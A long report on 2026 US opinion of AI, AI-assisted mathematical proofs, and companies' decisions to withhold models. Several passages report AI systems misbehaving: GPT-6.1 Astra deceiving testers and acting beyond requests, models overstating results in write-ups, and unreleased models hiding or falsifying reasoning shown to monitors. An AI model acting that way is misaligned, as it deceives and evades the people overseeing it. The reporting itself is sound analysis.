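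In the November 2026 elections, the side against data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballots on the issue, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The votes were in ten states, and voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control, according to Betz (2026) in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat after calling for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres. The new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called for a moratorium on them, as Ruddock (2026) describes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

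AI's influence on the races for Congress is harder to judge, because the polls appear to contradict each other. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the exit polls at face value. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that AI came last among the factors driving people's votes, at 1 per cent.

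The two results are compatible if the pollsters asked different kinds of question. A voter who calls prices, corruption, the president and data centres all major factors will probably say prices if she has to name the one thing that decided her vote. Buchanan's result is therefore the better guide to whether AI decided the election, and NBC's to how many people cared about it. When Buchanan asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, his respondents also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, likewise concludes that AI did not decide most votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

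Newsweek's evidence for a larger effect is weak. The magazine rated members of Congress on their support for AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". But Democrats won nearly every competitive race, so most of the losers were bound to be Republicans, and Republicans support data centres far more than Democrats do. To show that enthusiasm for AI lost them votes, Newsweek would need to compare that proportion with the proportion of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts.

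In South Carolina, Annie Andrews defeated the Republican senator Darline Graham after attacking her as "Data Center Darline." *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Graham had received $4.5 million from AI interests, making her the biggest bet of the industry's campaign groups. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concludes that these groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

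The industry's main group, Leading the Future, had started with more than $100 million, but by October it was reporting no new donations for the quarter (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). According to Gage's figures, groups that want more regulation outspent groups that want less, by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The victories of AI's critics therefore don't show that voters resisted a flood of industry money.

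### Which explanations fit the timing

Commentators usually blame the turn in public opinion on exaggerated promises, unwanted AI features, fear for jobs, electricity bills, and distrust of AI companies. All five are probably real grievances, but opinion changed at particular times and in particular groups, and a grievance that stayed the same throughout can't explain that change.

Promises that people believed may have hurt public opinion of AI more than broken promises did. Broken promises are the weakest explanation for the turn, because so few people say that AI has fallen short. Asked on television whether the world would still need humans, Bill Gates answered, "Not for most things." Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told a Newsweek discussion that AI executives' public warnings about job losses had reinforced people's anxieties. The executives disagree about such warnings.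 Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" after Dario Amodei repeated his warning of a serious employment crisis. Jensen Huang complained of "doomer" narratives, some of them from the companies that buy his chips.

Fear for jobs seems to explain the late rise in concern among young adults best. The share of them expecting fewer jobs rose by 12 points in two years, while the share concerned about AI in general rose by 16. In March 2026, 81 per cent of the youngest adults in Quinnipiac's survey expected fewer job opportunities, more than in any older generation. The fear has some basis, since the hiring shortfall in the occupations most exposed to AI is concentrated among people their age. Most workers who expect a worse job market don't expect to suffer themselves. Only 30 per cent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete, up from 21 per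 cent a year earlier.

Job fears can't fully explain the rise in concern about AI even among young people, because young people also led the rise in worry about schools and the environment. Nor do job fears easily explain why people aged 50 to 64 became less concerned while the share of them expecting job losses rose from 69 to 72 per cent. Perhaps this group expects to retire before the losses come, but Pew did not ask.

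Electricity bills explain much of the opposition to data centres, and the ballot measures show how strong that opposition is. But the fight over data centres spread across the country mainly in 2025 and 2026, too late to explain the jump in 2023.

Americans may resent having AI forced on them, but this has been poorly measured. In Talker's poll, 46 per cent thought AI was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape, and a further 29 per cent thought social media or employers were pushing it on them. Pew found in 2025 that 61 per cent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. Neither pollster has a long series of results, so it is unclear whether the feeling grew as companies added assistants to email and search. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard something similar from voters. He said they felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control,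 rather than being angry about any one thing AI had done. Americans' views on the pace of AI are well documented. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 64 per cent think it is developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that about eight in ten want the government to give priority to protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

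Distrust of AI companies is widespread and not new. In September 2026, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In both 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59 per cent lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Over that period, Democrats became more distrustful (from 59 to 65 per cent) and Republicans less so (from 60 to 53). Democrats' lack of confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points, and Republicans' fell by nine. Donald Trump returned to the White House between the two surveys, so some of what looks like opinion about AI is probably opinion about who is in charge of it. That can't be the main cause of the hostility to AI, however, because 49 per cent of Republicans are still more concerned than excited about it, and only about one in ten are more excited.

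### Other countries and earlier booms

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. In 2025, 59 per cent of people in a multi-country survey reported by Stanford University expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55 per cent in 2024. The comparable figure in a Quinnipiac poll of Americans in March 2026 was 34 per cent. The questions and samples differ, so the 25-point gap is only approximate, but optimism has risen across the surveyed countries as a whole while falling in the United States.

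Opinion also varies widely between countries. In the 2024 round, at least eight in ten people in China and Indonesia saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products, against about four in ten in the United States and Canada. Online surveys in poorer countries mostly reach educated city dwellers, who may be more enthusiastic than the rest of the population. Still, people in many countries use chatbots and remain hopeful, so using them does not automatically make people hostile.

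William Quinn, a finance lecturer at Queen's University Belfast who co-wrote a history of financial bubbles, thinks the American mood is new. "I can't really remember a boom with such active hostility to it," he told the New York Times in an article republished by The Star as *Tech leaders are all in on AI. The public, not so much*. He said that electricity, bicycles and motor cars raised hopes as well as fears. The article suggests the difference is partly because anyone could join the California gold rush, or at least imagine doing so, whereas starting an AI company takes expertise and a great deal of money.

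Nobody can check Quinn's claim properly, because regular opinion polls began only in the 1930s. Britain's railway boom of the 1840s is a partial counterexample. Landowners fought lines across their estates, and William Wordsworth campaigned in verse against a railway to Windermere, but many middle-class families were eagerly buying railway shares. Genetically modified crops are a closer match. Companies invested heavily in them in the 1990s, and European campaigners and shoppers objected so strongly that the European Union approved no new ones for cultivation or sale between 1998 and 2004. But Europeans who disliked the crops mostly refused to eat them, while Americans who dislike AI often keep using it.

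## Mathematical results announced too soon, then achieved, and the problem of honest assessment

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced solutions to ten unsolved problems and then deleted the announcement. A well-informed person might then have doubted that AI could prove a new theorem. Thirteen months later, a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

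### The ten Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems in papers and talks. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each one as open or solved. "Open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), he hoped that modern methods would solve the more obscure problems and leave a core of hard ones.

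In October 2025 another mathematician, Mehtaab Sawhney, asked GPT-5 about an Erdős problem listed as open, and it pointed him to a paper that had already solved it. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from a university to work at OpenAI, then used GPT-5 to search for similar cases. Sellke announced that it had found solutions to ten problems "listed as open" and partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, made a stronger claim, writing that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

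Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found existing papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted his post. Sellke's wording had been accurate, but changing "listed as open" to "unsolved" made the claim false. The Decoder reports that other OpenAI researchers had repeated the false version.

Some critics then erred in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". But GPT-5 had given references, and Weil had presented the solutions as new. The references were useful because a forgotten solution helps mathematicians little more than having none. In the following months AI tools helped to reclassify about 100 more problems as solved, mostly by this kind of search.

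### The proofs of 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI again announced that a model had settled an Erdős problem, and this time the claim was correct. Erdős had asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and believed this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An unreleased model disproved this during evaluation, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026).

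The Unique Games Conjecture followed on 6 October. It concerns puzzles with many unknowns, in which each rule links two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the rules can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing one value and following the rules from there. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that the task becomes intractable when only nearly all the rules can hold. More precisely, for puzzles with enough possible values, no efficient method could always distinguish a puzzle in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 per cent can, unless a whole class of famously hard problems is easy. If he was right, no efficient program can do better than the standard approximate methods on many practical problems.

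OpenAI published its proof together with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hardly anyone understood the argument at that point. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes text messages from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and called its central construction "some alien craziness".

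Some specialists had taken the news seriously before a proof was available to read. On 11 September Dor Minzer of MIT heard a rumour that OpenAI had a proof. Three days later he and two doctoral students posted a 95-page paper on a weaker result, which they had expected to spend months writing up, according to Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026).

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The function encodes the distribution of the prime numbers, and the hypothesis, if true, gives the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In August 2026 Claude tried to prove it and failed, but raised the proportion of zeros known to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026)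 reports that Anthropic, Claude's maker, did not think the same methods would yield a full proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) reports that he had also tried to produce a version for human readers, but it had passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its mathematical library, declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

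An internal Claude model solved the invariant subspace problem on 2 December. In finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation of a complex space keeps at least one line in place, though it may stretch the line, and mathematicians use such lines to break a transformation into simpler parts. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, the open question was whether every bounded transformation of an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, which has lengths and angles like ordinary space, also keeps in place some smaller closed subspace other than the single point zero. The model built a transformation that does not, so the answer is no.

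*5 страниц против столетия исследований* (Antipov, 2026) notes that the proof of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed it, and Claude also produced a Lean version. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes how outsiders rebuilt that version from scratch and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it. They also confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians had long known counterexamples in a broader class of spaces, so a proof about those would not have been new.

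### Why the true claims were easy to dismiss

To people who didn't follow mathematics closely, OpenAI's announcement of May 2026 looked like its announcement of October 2025, since both were about a decades-old Erdős problem. Anyone who remembered the first could easily assume that the model had again found the answer in somebody's paper. That explanation could not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no paper to find, but a reader needs to know some mathematics to see this.

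OpenAI's October release of 722 papers gave doubters more material. The next day, the company withdrew three of them (0.4 per cent) because of a sign error and patched 14 others. None of the three had a Lean version. The catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This was much more careful than Weil's post, though a warning in the notes to a software repository reaches fewer people than a headline about a retraction.

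Some of the doubt about the Riemann proof was ordinary prudence. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. So it made sense for Yates (2026) to write "Huge news, if true" in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement. The checks were nearly complete a few hours later, but around 23 November the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still treated the result as uncertain. Nobody has measured how much of this hesitation goes back to the Erdős affair, and disappointment over GPT-5 that summer had already made people wary of OpenAI's claims.

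Experts had also been too cautious. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records had seen a 10 per cent chance that, by the end of the year, AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium problems, a list of famous questions that includes the Riemann hypothesis.

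### What a proof checker settles

Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a proof only if each step follows from a few fixed rules and axioms. Finding a proof can take a genius or a great deal of computing, but checking one written in Lean is mechanical. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, one independent checker went through the whole Riemann proof in under 28 minutes. Mathematicians needed months to check the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and they are still reading a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

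The checker's result doesn't depend on who submitted the proof, so it makes no difference that Alpöge's employer had floated its shares the day before, or that an AI wrote the code. This makes mathematics the easy case for judging claims about AI, because outsiders don't have to trust the company or even understand the proof.

People who rely on a proof checker have to make sure that it is checking the right statement. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London explains the necessary tests, the first of which is whether the formal statement matches the theorem. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. One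 paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean" could easily assume that a computer had checked the proof of the conjecture.

The second test is whether the code runs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had compiled it, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

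The Riemann proof passed these tests and two more. Experts had already vetted its statement as part of Lean's standard library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The variety matters because, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes, programmers had found bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026. An AI could in principle exploit such a bug to get a false theorem accepted, although Breitner has not seen one do so unless asked. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem.

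Even a perfect proof checker can't settle disputes about credit. OpenAI announced in September that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium problem about the equations of fluid flow. It later corrected the announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish mathematicians, one of whom said "the method is ours", according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026). Checking a proof also doesn't show whether the same model can do other kinds of work, such as running an office or planning a wedding.

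### Claims without a checker

Most claims about AI concern work that no proof checker can verify, such as whether a tool makes people faster. People are poor judges of this even in their own work. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who maintained large open-source projects, had them list 246 real tasks, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed.

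The sample was small, and the likely range was 2 to 39 per cent slower. The programmers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for an AI to add. But the gap between their perceived and measured speed is hard to dismiss, and it casts doubt on every survey in which workers rate their own gains from AI.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that programmers who had taken part the first time were now about 18 per cent faster with AI, with a range from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were about 4 per cent faster, with a range from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. Both ranges include no effect, but METR thinks the true gain is probably larger. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back some tasks, presumably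 those where AI helps most, because they did not want to risk having to do them without it. The tools had become so popular that the trial was difficult to run, and METR decided to redesign it.

Claims about research are even harder to check, because readers often have only the researcher's account of the results. In October 2026 Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, a test in which models had to invent a way of training AI systems. Epoch compared their methods with a good one that people had devised and the models had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups made these results sound better than they were.

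Epoch could see the exaggeration only because it knew how well the human method worked. A company that uses an agent on an unsolved question has no such result to compare against, and if it relies on the agent's summary, it may repeat Weil's mistake without knowing it. Two newer models did better on the same task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent methods.

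### Underclaiming and the AI effect

Researchers can also mislead by understating what AI can do. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University and later at Anthropic, described this in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). Researchers in his field, which studies how computers process language, had grown so wary of hype that they often reported failures as broader or more lasting than they were.

One of his examples was a well-known 2017 experiment in which two researchers added a distracting sentence to the passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 question-answering programs fell from 75 to 36 per cent. Later papers cited this as evidence that language programs in general could not read, although none of the 16 was a modern language model, and newer models did much better on the same test. Bowman thought that such claims damaged the field's credibility and left people unprepared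 for harm from systems that worked. He was writing before ChatGPT, and many of the failures he discussed are long gone, but people make the same mistake when they quote METR's 19 per cent, which was measured with the models of early 2025, as a fact about AI tools in general.

The AI effect is a related habit, in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess and speech recognition are both examples. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, called the pattern an odd paradox, because it leaves AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. Some researchers think people do this because they want to keep a special place for human beings.

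There can also be a good reason to decide, after a machine has mastered a task, that the task does not require general intelligence. Before Deep Blue, it was plausible that playing chess at the highest level did. Deep Blue then beat the world champion but could do nothing else, which showed that chess could be mastered without general intelligence. The same could turn out to be true of proving theorems. Williams considers it possible that the ability behind the Riemann proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

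Whether a revised view is fair or just an excuse depends mostly on whether the person says what has changed. A critic who thought in 2025 that no LLM could find a deep new proof, and now calls such proofs clever search, should admit that the first prediction failed. He can then argue that search is not enough for running a company or making a scientific discovery, and name a task that would change his mind.

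### Whether overclaiming does more harm

Critics of the industry answer that exaggerating what AI can do is more dangerous than underrating it. Companies have a financial motive to exaggerate, and the people harmed are often not those who believed the claims. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue along these lines in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), which is largely about software that organisations bought on the strength of claims nobody had tested independently. Hospitals across the United States, for example, used a program from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients in 2021, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and sent alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. An unfairly harsh review would have cost Epic some sales but would not have put any patients at risk.

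Shomir Wilson, a computer scientist at Pennsylvania State University, makes a similar argument about research funding. He writes that setting realistic expectations does researchers little harm compared with a sudden collapse in public interest (Wilson, 2025, in *NLP Meets the World*).

The critics are right about purchases, because a buyer who waits a year for better evidence usually loses little. Their argument is weaker about what to prepare for. A government that dismissed the claims about AI and mathematics in 2025 had less time to consider how such models could affect codes and computer security. Wilson himself follows the researcher James Hendler, who blamed the AI winter of the 1980s partly on AI researchers' having "disowned" expert systems that worked well in industry, so that the field got no credit for them. On that account, too little recognition of success helped cause the winter,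 along with too many promises.

### Reading a claim

Wilson advises researchers who talk to journalists to explain what a word such as "reason" or "understand" means in the case at hand, or use a plainer one, and to describe the test behind any claim about ability. When people use everyday shorthand about machines, he says, researchers should point it out without scolding them, then explain the technology's limits. He also suggests mentioning older successes that nobody thinks of as AI any more, such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books, because they show how long research takes to become useful.

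Readers can put the same advice to use from the other side:

- Find the word that carries the claim and ask what it means there. Weil's claim depended on "unsolved", and the famous figure for failed company pilots depended on "failing".
- Ask who could have shown that the claim was false, and whether they tried. A proof checker, a randomised trial or an answer hidden from the model can do this. A company's own summary can't, and neither can a model's.
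- Compare what was tested with what was announced. Lean code for a corollary does not prove the conjecture, and a gain on tidy programming tasks is not a gain for a whole company.
- Look up the model and the date, for failures as well as successes. A weakness found in a model more than a year old needs testing again before anyone repeats it.
- Apply the same questions to the correction. Bloom's reply to Weil was accurate, but some of the commentary that followed was nearly as wrong as Weil's post.
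- Before the next announcement, write down what result would change your mind, and keep the note.

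## Warnings that a model is too dangerous to release, from GPT-2 to 2026

A company can imply that a model is unusually powerful by refusing to release it. OpenAI did this when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, nearly four years before ChatGPT, and people still cite that decision as a reason to ignore later warnings.

### GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

GPT-2, a language model, could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would publish only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and automate spam.

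Newspapers shortened this to "too dangerous to release", and many researchers found it funny. Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist, joked on Twitter that his laboratory had also made an amazing breakthrough in language understanding but had scrapped it in case it fell into the wrong hands. Others raised the serious objection that outsiders could not check OpenAI's results or work on defences without the model. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to produce.

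OpenAI had called the decision an experiment, and in May it settled on a "staged release". It had started with a version 8 per cent of the full size, followed by one about a quarter of the size and then one about half. Universities studied the larger versions in the meantime and found that GPT-2's output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. OpenAI reported no malicious use of the versions already available. Five other groups had meanwhile built their own copies of the complete model.

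OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no actual cases. It said it could not know about every threat and expected more misuse once such models generated text more reliably.

The absence of misuse could mean that GPT-2 was harmless or that holding it back had worked. The second explanation is weak because five copies of the model existed, and anyone determined enough could have built another. OpenAI's forecast about later models was much more accurate. After ChatGPT appeared, machine-written spam, fake reviews and junk news sites became common. OpenAI had worried about the right harms several years too early, but most people remember only that it warned about GPT-2 and the harms did not follow.

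Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper with five others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that slowing AI down made little sense even in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By that standard, GPT-2 was far too early a model to hold back.

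### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay for criticism that accepts the seller's claims. Such critics agree that a technology will transform everything, but say the result will be terrible. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Cory Doctorow gives the example of people who accuse Meta of controlling minds with its advertising, and so repeat the overblown claim that attracts its investors.

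Vinsel was mainly complaining about journalists and academics, but his idea is more powerful when the seller issues the warning. Vice used it this way on a podcast page about AI and the end of the world. Warning that a model could cause a catastrophe implies that it is extraordinarily capable, and people who ignore advertisements may believe the warning because it sounds like a confession. If the company also withholds the model, outsiders can't test the claim. Talk of a future catastrophe also draws attention away from present faults, such as wrong answers, and any rules that follow will be easier for rich companies to obey than for small ones.

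None of this requires anyone to lie. A company's employees sincerely hold many opinions about its products, and the company has a commercial reason to publicise those that make the products sound important. Critics can also unintentionally add to the hype. Vinsel complained in 2024 that researchers who care about harm often study hyped technologies that hardly anyone uses yet, according to *Start Where the Pain Is* in Critical Studies of Education & Technology.

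The argument's weakness is that it applies equally to true and false warnings. A drug company that warns of addiction also implies that its painkiller is strong, and the drug may still be addictive. Criti-hype is therefore a reason to look for evidence beyond the company's word, but it doesn't mean the danger is invented. Some of that evidence existed in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased version of Claude, and computers had checked the proof. Companies did have very capable models in reserve, but this didn't establish whether those models were dangerous.

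### What a costly warning proves

People often accuse Amodei of stoking fear to protect Anthropic's market position. *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* rejects the charge because Amodei seems to feel obliged to describe what he expects. That is only an impression of his character, and a better reply is that a warning shows sincerity when it costs the company money.

However, the cost has to be larger than the benefit. Suppose a warning brings publicity worth $50 million. If it costs $10 million in lost sales, a company that doesn't believe the warning would still profit from issuing it. If it costs $200 million, only a company with another reason to issue it would do so. The relevant cost is the one the company expected when it decided, because the actual cost may turn out to be lower.

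OpenAI had no commercial product in February 2019, so it lost no sales by withholding GPT-2, and the decision made it much better known. The decision therefore can't show whether OpenAI sincerely believed the model was dangerous. Even a warning that cost a company sales would prove only that the company believed it, and the company could still be wrong.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In tests, the model had shown high levels of deception and had done more than testers asked without checking with them.

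Criti-hype fits this case badly. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after a newspaper had found out, which suggests it wasn't planned as publicity. The flaw would also put customers off. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that the main improvement was expected to be in handling tasks without human help. A company is unlikely to leave a model alone with its files if the model deceives people.

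For the same reason, the cancellation is weaker evidence of concern for the public than it first appears. A car maker that finds faulty brakes would postpone the launch even if it cared only about lawsuits. OpenAI did lose money, having paid to develop a model it could not sell, but it published no figure. Customers already had a strong model in GPT-6 Astra, which had gone on sale only weeks earlier, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so the visible setback was a delay of about a month to an upgrade.

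### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

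Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead. But investors did not seem to expect a large loss. Anthropic's shares, listed 11 days earlier, rose about 8 per cent to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Share prices move for many reasons, and Amodei could not have been sure of a rise when he made the decision.

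Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether this was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that researchers had been moved from other work, which a fake pause would not require. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) takes a middle position, that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes doesn't. Outsiders can't check the training schedule, but the evaluators whom Amodei promised in September to admit, with access roughly like an employee's, could.

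Even a sincere and expensive delay may achieve little. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress and found that it postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), who reports the estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

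Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, it would not use the model for research on improving later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The table combines its results with Lifland's. All the estimates assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

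| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Nearly all office work automated (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

These figures come from one model of events that have not happened, so the agreement between the two sets is not independent confirmation. The modeled delays are short because researchers keep working during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", and none of these measures would gain nearly that much.

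Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he thinks 85 is more accurate. Some critics therefore doubt Anthropic's motives because they think it exaggerates the danger, and others because they think the danger is real and its response far too small.

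### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. In tests, the models had been difficult or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a false account of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

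These employees had less to gain from a frightening story than their employers did. Many presumably own shares whose value depends on future releases, and they could lose their jobs for speaking to a reporter. That makes their sincerity easier to believe, but their claims are hard to check because they spoke anonymously about tests that outsiders have not seen. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which made a much milder request. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, and it required nothing of their employers at the time.

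One proposal under debate is to keep the strongest models inside the companies that build them. The companies might not lose much revenue, because they could sell access to products built on a model, or to its output, without offering the model itself. But keeping models internal wouldn't remove the danger. In 2019 OpenAI worried about what strangers would do with GPT-2, but unreleased models caused some of the worst incidents of 2026. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

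### Which warnings have come true

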